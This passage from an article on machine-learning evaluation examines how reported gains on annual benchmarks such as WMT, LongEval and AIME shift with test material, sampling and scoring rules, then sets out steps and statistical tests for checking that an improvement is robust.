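A harder test can also produce a slope above 1, as it did with the rebuilt image sets. The random division is weaker evidence than it looks, because it puts articles from the same three days into both the training and test sets, which probably makes the test easier. Liu and Ritter also had the computing budget for only one such division.

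The experiment with recent text is the most convincing. Both methods first learn from a large amount of unlabelled text. Liu and Ritter replaced that text, news mostly from 2007 to 2011, with news from 2016 to 2019. They kept the same training scripts and settings, so any tuning of those settings to the 1996 test set remained.

| Method | Unlabelled text | F1 on 1996 articles | F1 on 2020 articles |
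|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 2007–2011 | 92.46 | 87.31 |
| Flair | 2016–2019 | 90.91 | 88.46 |
| ELMo | 2007–2011 | 92.36 | 87.08 |
| ELMo | 2016–2019 | 92.11 | 90.79 |

Training ELMo on newer text raised its score by 3.7 points on the 2020 articles and lowered it by a quarter of a point on the 1996 ones. A researcher with only the old test set would have missed this improvement. The newer text removed only part of the loss, so other causes remain. Liu and Ritter found that scores dropped less for larger models and transformers. They also gave RoBERTa extra training on news from a single year, repeating this for each year from 2007 to 2019. Later years tended to give better results on the 2020 articles relative to the 1996 ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.55.

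The two test sets are 24 years apart, so the material in consecutive annual sets will usually differ much less than this.

### Search results from month to month

Web search changes faster than news style. LongEval, an annual evaluation that began in 2023, measures how well search systems keep up. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports its third round. The French search engine Qwant supplied queries and web pages, and the organisers inferred which pages were relevant from users' clicks. Teams trained their systems on data up to February 2023, then ran the same systems on a separate collection for each month from March to August. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant pages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

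The overall ranking was very stable. Kendall's tau with the March ranking was 0.93 in May and 0.89 in August, so only about one pair of systems in 20 swapped places over the five months. Most pairs were too far apart to swap, since scores in March ranged from 0.03 to 0.55.

The leader did lose its place, however. These are the scores of the best March entry, the best August entry and BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by the query words they contain:

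| System | March 2023 | May 2023 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACOON, run 1 | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 |
| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 |

RACOON led RISE by 0.059 in March and trailed by 0.032 in May. Chance can't explain a swing of 0.091, because the months averaged about 10,000 queries each, which puts the standard error of a gap between two systems at 0.01 or less. The August material was harder for nearly every system, including BM25, but the May material was harder for RACOON and not for RISE or BM25.

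A likely reason is that RACOON improved its results by using information about which pages were relevant to past queries. That information was fresh in March but five months older in August. A simple baseline that ranks pages higher if they were relevant to the same query before also dropped, from 0.529 to 0.374. RISE relied more on expanding queries with a language model and on matching queries to page titles and addresses, which should go out of date more slowly.

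Cancellieri and colleagues also calculated how much of each system's March lead over BM25 remained in May and August. RACOON kept 61% in May and 44% in August, while RISE kept 94% and 63%. A gain over a baseline can therefore shrink by more than half within months, even when the ranking of systems hardly changes.

System rankings were less stable in scientific search. The organisers took queries from CORE, a search engine for research papers, and compared a collection from November and December 2024 with one from January 2025. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.50 on the ordinary scores and 0.59 on standardised scores, which measure each system on each query relative to the other entries. Two entries from the OpenWebSearch team tied for first on the earlier collection, with 0.161. In January they scored higher, about 0.22, but came seventh and eighth. Three versions of BM25 from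 another team took the top places, with scores that rose from 0.10 to 0.29.

The January material was easier for most systems and much easier for a few of them. But the earlier collection had only 99 test queries, against 492 new ones in January, so sampling error probably accounts for much of the change in the systems' ranking.

The top system in the 2023 LongEval round probably lost its lead by chance. *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) reports systems' scores on queries from June, July and September 2022. The June leader came fourth in both later months, but it had led by only 0.002, on 98 queries. The June rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with the July rankings and 0.71 with the September rankings. The September figure understates the stability because the table puts entries with missing or zero September scores at the bottom.

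### Which translations the judges see

WMT can rarely afford to have people judge every translation, so they judge only a sample. For some language pairs, the sample has been as small as an eighth of the test set. In *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Lo and Knowles (2023) examined how much the choice of sample affected the rankings from 2019 to 2022.

To separate the effect of the sample from the judges' inconsistency, they replaced the judges with automatic metrics. With each metric, they ranked the systems on the full test set, then again on only the passages that WMT had given to people. Any difference between the two rankings had to come from the sample. In the 43 translation directions for which WMT had sampled whole documents, the order changed in 34 under chrF, a metric that compares short sequences of characters with a human translation, and in 37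 under sentence-level BLEU.

A single swap between two nearly equal systems counts as a change here, so these figures don't show that the rankings were badly wrong. Lo and Knowles also couldn't test the effect of context, because the metrics scored each passage without the surrounding text that WMT's judges see.

Part of the instability arose because WMT drew a separate sample for each system, so one system could get easier documents than another. Lo and Knowles simulated a different method, which takes a passage from each document in proportion to its length and uses the same passages for every system. In a typical run, the ranking of systems by chrF changed in 20 of the 43 directions instead of 34. Most of the remaining instability comes from judging only part of the test set, which no sampling method can avoid.

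A sample can also over-represent one kind of text, which affects a(t) as well as the sampling error. In 2022, WMT sampled passages of up to ten consecutive sentences from documents for 12 translation directions, which gave short documents too much weight. In Ukrainian to Czech, documents of 50 or more sentences made up 19% of the test set but only 4% of the sample. A system unusually good at long documents would have received little credit for it that year. If the organisers of the next campaign sampled in proportion to length, the system's measured gain would grow even if the system and the texts stayed the same.

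In 2025, the WMT organisers had people judge only the half of the texts that systems translated most differently. This saves effort, since judges learn little about which system is better from identical translations. But leaving out the texts on which systems agree tends to make gains larger than they would be on the full set, so the size of a gain in 2025 isn't directly comparable with one from a year when WMT sampled texts at random.

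### How the judges score

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, traces how the judges' task has changed. Until 2016, WMT's official ranking came from judges who put five translations of the same sentence in order. From 2017, they scored each translation from 0 to 100, a method that had agreed closely with the old one in a trial the year before. In 2019, for some language pairs, WMT began showing judges a system's translation of a whole document, sentence by sentence. By 2025, judges for most pairs were marking errors before giving a score. For Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean, they only marked errors, and a formula calculated the score by subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

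One of these changes had a side effect that the organisers had not intended. Some judges are stricter than others, so WMT converted every score x to

z = (x − the judge's average score) / (the standard deviation of the judge's scores)

Converting scores to z-scores works well if all judges see translations of similar quality. When judges scored separate sentences, nearly every batch of 100 contained translations from every system. Whole documents take up more of a batch, so a batch could cover only some of the systems, and a system's z-scores then depended on which other systems were in it. In an example from Knowles, a translation that scores 50 gets a z-score of 0.39 in a batch with scores of 0, 25, 50 and 75, but −0.39 in a batch with scores of 25, 50, 75 and 100.

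Knowles removed judges' scores for the human translations mixed in with the systems' output, then recalculated the rankings from 2018 to 2020. If z-scores corrected only for judges' strictness, the order of the remaining systems would stay the same. The order changed in 18 of the 25 rankings that used whole documents and in 4 of the 21 that used separate sentences. Removing the best system changed the order of the others in 17 of the document rankings and none of the sentence rankings.

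Most of the changes were small, but some affected first place. In Chinese-to-English translation in 2020, the official results put the VolcTrans system significantly ahead of all the others. When Knowles lowered the scores of the human translation to imitate a weaker entrant, VolcTrans dropped in rank and its lead was no longer significant. The entrants change every year, so under this method a system could gain or lose places because of which other teams took part.

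Knowles recommended that WMT, at a minimum, judge all systems on the same documents. In 2025, WMT judged every selected system on the same source texts.

### A leading metric that fell behind

A method can also drop in the rankings because the task it did well on has changed. WMT runs a separate contest for automatic metrics and scores them by how well they agree with human judges. In 2022, COMETKiwi was one of the best metrics that work without a human reference translation. The organisers reran the 2022 model as a baseline in 2025, and Lavie and colleagues report the result.

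Averaged over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations, COMETKiwi agreed with the human judges on which of two systems was better in 51.5% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. The figure was 78.3% for chrF and 76.7% for BLEU, which dates from 2002. The official ranking groups metrics that a statistical test can't separate. COMETKiwi was in the 18th of 20 groups for comparing systems and in the 20th for comparing translations of single passages. A deliberately handicapped program that reads only the translation, not the original text, ranked higher on both.

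The lack of a reference cannot be the only reason for COMETKiwi's poor result, because GPT-4.1 also judged translations without one and agreed with people in 84.9% of comparisons. The organisers have changed how they measure agreement since 2022, but this does not explain the result either, because the percentages above use the older measure and the new one gives almost the same order. Some translation teams had tuned their systems to score well on automatic metrics, which could mislead a metric of the same kind. But when the organisers repeated the comparison on a selection of systems to examine this, COMETKiwi's agreement on the newer measure rose only from 0.526 to 0.551.

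Lavie and colleagues suggest that the result may be due to harder and longer texts, fewer passages, and a wider range of languages and translation quality, but they say it needs more analysis. COMETKiwi was trained on human judgements of translations, mostly made between 2017 and 2019, so its training data included little like the 2025 material.

These results are three years apart, and WMT's material changed a great deal between them, so a fall this large is unlikely in a single year. But a team that had picked COMETKiwi for its 2022 result and still used it in 2025 to choose between systems would have done little better than guessing.

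### The same answers under different rules

Two audits from November 2026 scored the same system outputs in different ways, so any change in rank had to come from the scoring, not from the systems or the questions.

In one of them, Afolabi and Lee scored the 16 document-reading models under different rules. Their benchmark has two versions of the correct text, both made from the same human annotations. One lists the annotated blocks of each page, and the other presents the page as a single formatted document, with some of those blocks merged or rewritten. The scoring program can divide a model's output into segments and match each with a segment of the correct text.

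When the program matched segments, switching from one version of the correct text to the other gave an average tau of about 0.33 and reversed the order of almost a third of model pairs. In the most extreme comparison, GLM-OCR fell from second to 13th, while RolmOCR rose from 14th to fifth. The matching step causes these changes. If a model reads a paragraph perfectly but divides it differently from the reference, the program may pair it with the wrong segment and give it almost no credit. When the program compared each page as one long text instead, tau between the two versions was 0.77. Changing the formula that measures similarity had less effect, and tau averaged 0.78 across three common formulas.

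These figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 models. One of the low tau values, 0.40, has a 95% interval from just below 0 to 0.77. The large moves of individual models still fit the explanation, but no one has shown which version of the correct text agrees better with human readers.

The other audit, *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026), mainly covered systems that find relations between people, places and organisations in documents. It included 57 checks on pairs of systems, each changing one scoring rule, and the order of the pair flipped in 13. Ten of the flips came from the choice between applying one fixed confidence threshold to all systems and letting each use its own.

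That count overstates the danger of scoring rules. The fixed threshold lowered F1 by 47 to 61 points for one family of systems, because those systems had never produced confidence values meant for such a threshold. An organiser who noticed a loss that large would probably change the rule.

The three other flips came from correcting the answer key, which also happens in practice. The original annotators had missed many true relations, so systems lost points for finding them. Lu and colleagues looked at a measure that researchers often quote, the difference between a system's score on relations within one sentence and its score on relations that span several. Under the original key, this difference was 3.1 points larger for one system than for its rival. Under the corrected key, it was 0.5 points smaller, which is within the margin of error. Lu and colleagues had to retrain the published systems,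 and their copies scored 3.6 to 10 points below the published results, so the reversal may not hold for the originals.

Their paper also proves that if A leads B by more than the sum of the amounts by which a new rule moves each score, the order can't change. Suppose A leads by 8 points, and a corrected key moves A's score by 5 points and B's by 2. Even if A's score falls and B's rises, A stays ahead by a point. The same arithmetic applies when the test material changes, which is why large gains usually keep their sign from year to year while the order of the top few systems often changes.

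## How to check that an improvement is robust

A team that wants to know how much of a new method's lead will last can prevent most of the inflation before it scores anything. It can then estimate the lead by scoring the new and the old method on several years' questions. In order, the steps are:

1. Fix both methods, and the comparison that will count, before scoring.
2. Tune only on older years' test sets.
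3. Keep a separate tuning split for choices made during training.
4. Run several random seeds of both methods.
5. Rerun the old method on the new questions.
6. Score both methods on every year available.
7. Finish on a fresh test set.

### Before any scoring

Fixing the methods in advance reduces b(t), the inflation that comes from using a year's questions to select, tune or train a system. The team records everything that can affect the score, such as the trained weights, the prompt and the scoring program. This takes no computing time, but a team that finds a bug after scoring must either report the faulty system's results or disclose a second attempt. Fixing the methods doesn't address contamination, since the model may already have learned the questions.

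Tuning on older years also reduces b(t), because the new questions play no part in the design. In *Towards Reliable Neural Machine Translation with Consistency-Aware Meta-Learning*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the 2006 set of a Chinese–English translation evaluation for development and tested their system on the sets from 2002 to 2005 and 2008. But a year used for tuning no longer counts as evidence of a gain, so a team with six past years might tune on two and keep four for testing. The chosen settings may also suit the older material better than the new.

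The tuning split solves a problem that came with neural networks. A network goes through its training data many times, and developers usually keep the copy from whichever pass scored best on the development set. This makes every version's development score a little too high, so researchers now compare versions on the test set instead. In *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, van der Goot (2021) checked 100 randomly selected papers from the 2010 and 2020 meetings of ACL, a leading language-processing conference. Half of the 2010 papers had scored fewer than four new models on test data, compared with a quarter of the 2020 papers.

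van der Goot proposes a fourth portion of data, the tune split, which serves only to pick the best training pass. Developers can then compare versions on the development set and save the test set for the final comparison. In a trial with two grammar-analysis programs on nine languages, the extra split often changed which hyperparameters came out best, but none of the differences in test score was significant. The benefit is a development score that developers can trust. The cost is less training data, though a team can add the tune split back for its final training run. The development set still wears out if the team compares many versions on it.

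### Several seeds, and a strong rival

The lasting gain g is specific to one pair of trained systems, so it partly reflects their random seeds. To compare the methods themselves, a researcher has to average over seeds. Suppose each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of 0.7 points from seeds alone. With six runs of each, the minimum that Reimers and Gurevych advised for shared tasks, it falls to 0.3. This takes six times the computing for both methods, and outsiders can't do it for a commercial model they can't retrain. The extra runs don't reduce sampling error, because every run answers the same questions.

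Rerunning the old method on the new test set lets the year's difficulty cancel out of the gain. Scores copied from an earlier paper are a poor substitute, even when the test set is the same. Weng and colleagues list the Transformer, then the standard design for translation, twice in one table. It averages 43.26 BLEU points in the row credited to its original authors and 44.41 in the row for the version Weng and colleagues trained themselves. The difference is about twice the 0.57-point lead they report over the strongest earlier system.

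A weak rival does more damage than a mismatched score, because it inflates g itself and more test sets won't expose the problem.

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) examined papers on search published from 1998 to 2008. It found dozens of reported improvements on TREC collections, many of them statistically significant, but little sign that search had improved overall. Researchers often compared their systems against baselines that scored below the median of the original TREC entries, and only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic entry.

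*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, the companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, covers 108 papers that used 83 variants of 11 basic test collections between them, so few results were directly comparable. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, scored a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.248 on the seventh-year TREC collection, beating all but four of the results published since its release. Results did improve steadily on one task, a 2003 web task that asked systems to find key pages on a topic. Lin (2018) quotes the group's diagnosis that weak baselines "can create an illusion of incremental improvement".

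Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, think that later writers overstated the result. The 2009 graphs compared short-query experiments with the best TREC scores, which usually came from entries that used the full topic descriptions. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only short-query results, published systems had beaten the best TREC score more than once, and on two collections most of them had, although weak baselines were still common.

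They also tested whether a gain over a weak system predicts a gain over a strong one. They took 71 entries from three years of TREC's web track and applied six published techniques for making search results cover more meanings of a query. A significant gain over a weak entry did not reliably predict a similar gain over a strong one, and some techniques made strong entries worse. Testing on several weak entries made serious harm to a strong system less likely, but it still did not reliably predict a gain.

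*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* introduces PLatour, which lets a small language model use a larger model's internal representation of the question. The researchers also built control versions, including one in which they trained the small model further on its own. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, PLatour raised the small model's accuracy by 8.5 points and beat the best control by 0.2 points. On MATH-500, it gained 4.8 points over the plain small model but finished 4 points behind the best control.

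This step requires the work of tuning a rival system as carefully as one's own, and nobody can be sure of having found the strongest rival.

### Forecasting next year's gain

Scoring both systems on every available year shows how much a(t) and e(t) change the gain, which can't be seen from a single year. This takes little work if both systems still run and the old test sets are public. A team has to leave out any year that it tuned on or that either system was trained on.

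Suppose, as an invented case, that a new method beats an old one by 2.0, 0.5 and 1.4 points on three years' sets. The mean gain is 1.3 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.75. With k years, two intervals follow:

95% confidence interval for the lasting gain = mean ± t × s / √k

95% prediction interval for next year's gain = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only a few values. It is 4.30 for three years, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. For the three gains, the confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.2 and the prediction interval from about −2.5 to 5.1.

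Someone deciding whether to expect the lead again next year needs the prediction interval. The confidence interval is for g, the average gain over many years, but next year's result will be a single gain, affected by that year's material and sampling error. The 1 under the square root allows for both. With ten years of results and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.8, while the prediction interval would still run from −0.5 to 3.1. The new method would almost certainly be better on average but could still lose next year. A user who will run the method for many years and doesn't mind a bad one can use the confidence interval.

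With three years of data, most of the interval's width comes from not knowing how much the gain varies from year to year. Given these three gains, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.7 points. If the gains are taken at face value, the new method has an 86% chance of leading again next year.

A team can narrow the forecast by using the results on individual questions within each year. If every set has 2,000 questions and the systems disagree on 10% of them, sampling error alone gives each year's gain a standard error of 0.7 points, nearly all of the observed 0.75. If the team assumes that changes in the material add no further variation, it can pool the 6,000 questions and predict a gain between −0.3 and 2.9 points for next year, but three years are too few to check that assumption. Both versions of the calculation also depend on next year being similar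 to the earlier ones, so a change in the task or the scoring rules can put the gain outside the interval.

### Published results read by year

The researchers who built PLatour also published AIME scores by year for nine systems, each of which answered every question 16 times. The table shows three of them, all using the same 4-billion-parameter model: as released, helped by a 35-billion-parameter model through PLatour, and after further training on its own that rewarded correct answers.

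| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (first paper only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model as released | 60.0 | 57.3 | 67.9 | 52.5 | 56.7 |
| With PLatour | 73.1 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 70.2 | 78.3 |
| After further training | 75.8 | 76.9 | 82.1 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| Gain of further training over release | 15.8 | 19.6 | 14.2 | 19.6 | 22.9 |
| Gain of further training over PLatour | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

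The same checkpoint of the further-trained model scored 82% on the 2024 problems and 72% on the 2025 ones. All nine systems scored 4 to 15 points lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, so the 2025 problems were probably harder.

Its gain over the model as released averages 18.4 points, and the prediction interval for another year runs from about 8 to 29. Its lead over PLatour was positive in all five years and averages 2.3 points. The confidence interval for that average lead, 0.3 to 4.2, excludes zero, but the prediction interval for another year runs from −2.5 to 7.1, so PLatour could well come out ahead on another AIME.

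The older years are suspect, though, because nearly all the problems from 2022 and 2023 overlap with the training collection. Without those two years and one overlapping problem from 2026, the lead over PLatour averages 1.3 points, with a prediction interval from −1.2 to 3.9.

On the clean problems, the gain over the model as released was 14, 20 and 25 points in the three years. The same calculation gives a prediction interval of −6 to 45 points for this gain, which looks absurd. The formula uses only the three yearly gains and ignores the questions they came from. Across all 80 clean problems, the gain is 18 points, which would be hard to explain by chance.

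Keeping only the clean problems leaves two from 2022 and four from 2023, and the researchers warn against treating the scores on either set as a result for its year. On the two from 2022, the further-trained model and the released one both scored 68.75%, so a gain of 15.8 points fell to zero. On the four from 2023, the gain was still 15.6 points.

In the translation results from Weng and colleagues, the forecast depends heavily on which system theirs is compared with. Their system beat the Transformer they had trained themselves by 2.9, 2.5, 2.7, 4.3 and 3.7 BLEU points on the five test years, which gives a prediction interval of 0.9 to 5.5. It beat the strongest earlier system that used no extra data by 0.80, 0.87, 0.65, 0.15 and 0.36 points, which gives an interval of −0.4 to 1.5. By 2023, researchers had worked with these test sets for well over a decade, so b(t) may not be zero in either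 comparison.

### Tests across several sets

Prediction intervals assume that gains on different sets are on a common scale and roughly follow a bell curve. For sets that differ more than AIME does from year to year, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends tests that use only the order of the results. A high average can hide bad results on most sets if the method does very well on one.

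Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. In the paper's example, a program that builds decision trees runs on 14 data sets, once with one of its settings fixed at zero and once with that setting tuned. The tuned version wins on ten, loses on two and ties on two. The test ranks the 14 differences by size, ignoring direction, then adds up the ranks separately for wins and losses, splitting the ranks of the ties evenly between the two totals. The wins total 93 and the losses 12. With 14 data sets, the difference is significant if the smaller of the two totals is 21 or less, so the tuned version is significantly better.

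The sign test can count wins on data sets as well as on questions. Demšar's table lists five wins out of five as significant at the 0.05 level, but the exact test requires six out of six. The Wilcoxon test also requires at least six data sets. Three years of results can't give a p-value below 0.25 on either test, even if the new method wins every year.

Researchers sometimes count only the wins that are significant on their own. Demšar argues against this with an extreme example, in which method A beats method B on all 1,000 independent data sets but never by a significant margin. Any one of those wins could be luck, but A would be very unlikely to win all 1,000 by luck.

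With more than two methods, the Friedman test ranks them on each set and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, a follow-up test looks for the pairs that differ. For m methods on N sets, two average ranks have to be at least this far apart:

critical difference = q × √( m(m + 1) / (6N) )

The value of q is 3.16 for ten methods at the 0.05 level. With ten entrants and five years of results, two entrants would need average ranks 6.1 places apart for the difference to be significant. If the team had named one rival in advance and compared the other methods only with it, 5.3 places would be enough. García and Herrera (2008) later proposed more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

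These tests check whether one method is better overall. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) examine how to count the sets on which it is better. The usual approach, counting the sets with a p-value below 0.05, overestimates the number. In their 1,000 simulations of two equally good methods on 100 independent sets, this count was at least one 96% of the time, although the correct count was always zero.

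Their simplest correction works as follows:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the N sets and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by N, the next by N − 1, the next by N − 2, and so on.
3. Stop at the first product above 0.05, and count the sets before it.

In the simulation, this correction overstated the number of wins 0.1% of the time. It also identifies which sets the wins came from, a use known as Holm's procedure, and it stays valid when the sets overlap. When the sets are independent, a correction based on Fisher's method of combining p-values can detect more wins. The Fisher-based correction overstated the number of wins in 2.1% of simulations with independent sets, but in 23% when some of the sets were correlated.

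Different methods give different answers when comparing two grammar-analysis programs, Mate and Redshift. Mate scored higher on all seven kinds of English text, which has a probability of 0.016 under the sign test if the programs are equally good. The seven p-values are 0.005, 0.038, 0.082, 0.091, 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166. Counting the p-values below 0.05 gives two wins. The simple correction gives one, because 7 × 0.0046 is 0.03 but 6 × 0.0376 is 0.23. Fisher's method gives at least five, because so many fairly small p-values are unlikely to occur together by chance.

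Fisher's method is usually acceptable for combining p-values across years of an annual evaluation, because different years share no questions. The result applies only to the two trained models that the team scored, unless the team trained each method with several random seeds.

The p-values also have to be one-sided, because a two-sided test detects losses as well as gains. Dror and colleagues apply the same correction to a comparison of two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages, and it identifies six languages where the programs differ. Their accuracy figures show that the new program was worse in three of the six (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian), so the gain didn't replicate there.

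### When there is only one data set

Many test sets have no versions from earlier or later years, so researchers divide the data they have in several ways and repeat the comparison on each division. They disagree about how to divide it.

Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick argued in 2019 for random re-splitting, which means shuffling all the examples, dividing them into new training, development and test portions, and repeating this many times. Van der Goot quotes their reason, that a single standard split "may result in avoidable Type I error", meaning a false finding that one method is better. A gain that appears in nearly every shuffle doesn't depend on which examples are in the standard test set.

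Anders Søgaard and colleagues objected in 2021 that shuffling puts sentences from the same document into both the training and test portions, which makes the test unrealistically easy. They proposed splits in which the test portion differs from the training portion in some chosen way. Van der Goot reports that, in their results, these splits predicted performance on new data better than standard splits did but still overestimated it by a wide margin.

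Random splits estimate e(t), along with the luck of the training data, but they don't measure a(t) because every shuffle draws from the same mixture of material. When Liu and Ritter reshuffled the data for their name taggers, for example, articles from the same three days ended up in both the training and test sets. Splits that make the two sets deliberately different bring in some of a(t), but the size of the effect depends on what the researcher chose to vary. A split by date comes closest to an annual evaluation, so a team worried about next year's set should train on the older documents and test on the newest ones. A team that only wants to know whether a gain could be luck can shuffle, keeping each document whole.

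van der Goot adds that neither proposal prevents overfitting. If everyone uses the same new splits, people will tune on them, and if every paper makes its own, results from different papers are hard to compare. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers, take a milder line than the 2021 objection, although Søgaard worked on both. They conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation and that there is "no one right answer".

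### A fresh test set, private or public

A fresh test set removes b(t) almost entirely, since nobody could have tuned or trained on its questions. This step takes the most work, because people have to write and check new questions, and the set is fully effective only the first time it is used. It also adds only one more year of data, with its own a(t) and e(t). If the invented method lost by 0.5 points on a fresh set, the loss would be well inside the prediction interval. The team should add the result to the other three, which would lower the mean gain from 1.3 to 0.85.

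Researchers disagree about whether a fresh set should ever become public. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that a test of language models has leaked once someone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. They conclude that the field should choose robustness over reproducibility when the two conflict. They all worked on the paper at Kaggle, which Google owns.

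The best examples of a robust check are competitions whose answers did not exist when teams submitted, so nobody could have memorised them. In one, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published laboratory findings. In the Konwinski Prize, a version of SWE-bench, organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on software problems that people reported in the meantime.

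The main objection to private test sets is that outsiders can't verify the scores. Sculley and colleagues concede that other researchers can't reproduce results on hidden test sets. OpenAI had engineers check SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks for broken ones, but only the owner of a private set can check it for faulty questions. Testing a commercial model on a private set also means sending the questions to the company's servers and trusting the company not to keep them.

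Competition data can also leak the answers. In a Kaggle contest on detecting alien radio signals, organisers added artificial signals to real telescope recordings but stored the two kinds of data at different numerical precision. This left a tiny difference in the averages that was enough to tell them apart. Sculley and colleagues list many such accidents, but argue that thousands of competing teams find leaks quickly, which is an advantage over a private test set that a single company runs for itself.

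Some benchmarks publish only some of their questions. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether models stick to a given document, publishes half. A model that does much better on the public half has probably seen those questions. LiveBench regularly adds questions and keeps the newest ones private. Annual evaluations such as WMT release everything after the deadline, so outsiders can check official scores on questions that no entrant had seen.

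New questions also need a neutral source. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (*In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, 2025) warn that a benchmark may stop representing its task if it keeps adding questions because current models fail them. Such questions can also favour models that were not used to find them, which would show up as a change in a(t).

### What a report of a gain should contain

Published comparisons often leave out what a reader needs to judge them. Gevers and colleagues cite a survey of 212 papers on language models in which only 20.7% controlled well enough for such things as prompt wording and output settings. A report of a gain should contain:

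- The exact version of both systems, the date on which the team fixed them, and the training cutoff of each.
- The sets the team tuned on, and how many versions it scored on every set, including the final one.
- Both systems' scores for each year, with the number of questions and an interval for the paired difference, including the years in which the new method lost.
- The number of seeds and how much the score varied between them.
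- How the team tuned the old method, and the best result anyone has published on the same set.
- The prompts, the scoring program and its settings.
- The mean gain over the years and the prediction interval for the next one.
- Each system's answer to every question, so that others can rescore them under different rules.

Researchers can easily leave out the best earlier result when it makes their own look weak. Armstrong and colleagues set up an online database of search results so that authors and reviewers could look up the best one, and suggested testing every new technique on more than one search system. They expected that few new methods would compare well with established systems, and that papers describing the rest would risk rejection.

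The main claim for the invented method would be that it led by 2.0, 0.5 and 1.4 points in three years, an average of 1.3 points, and that its lead next year will probably be between −2.5 and 5.1 points.
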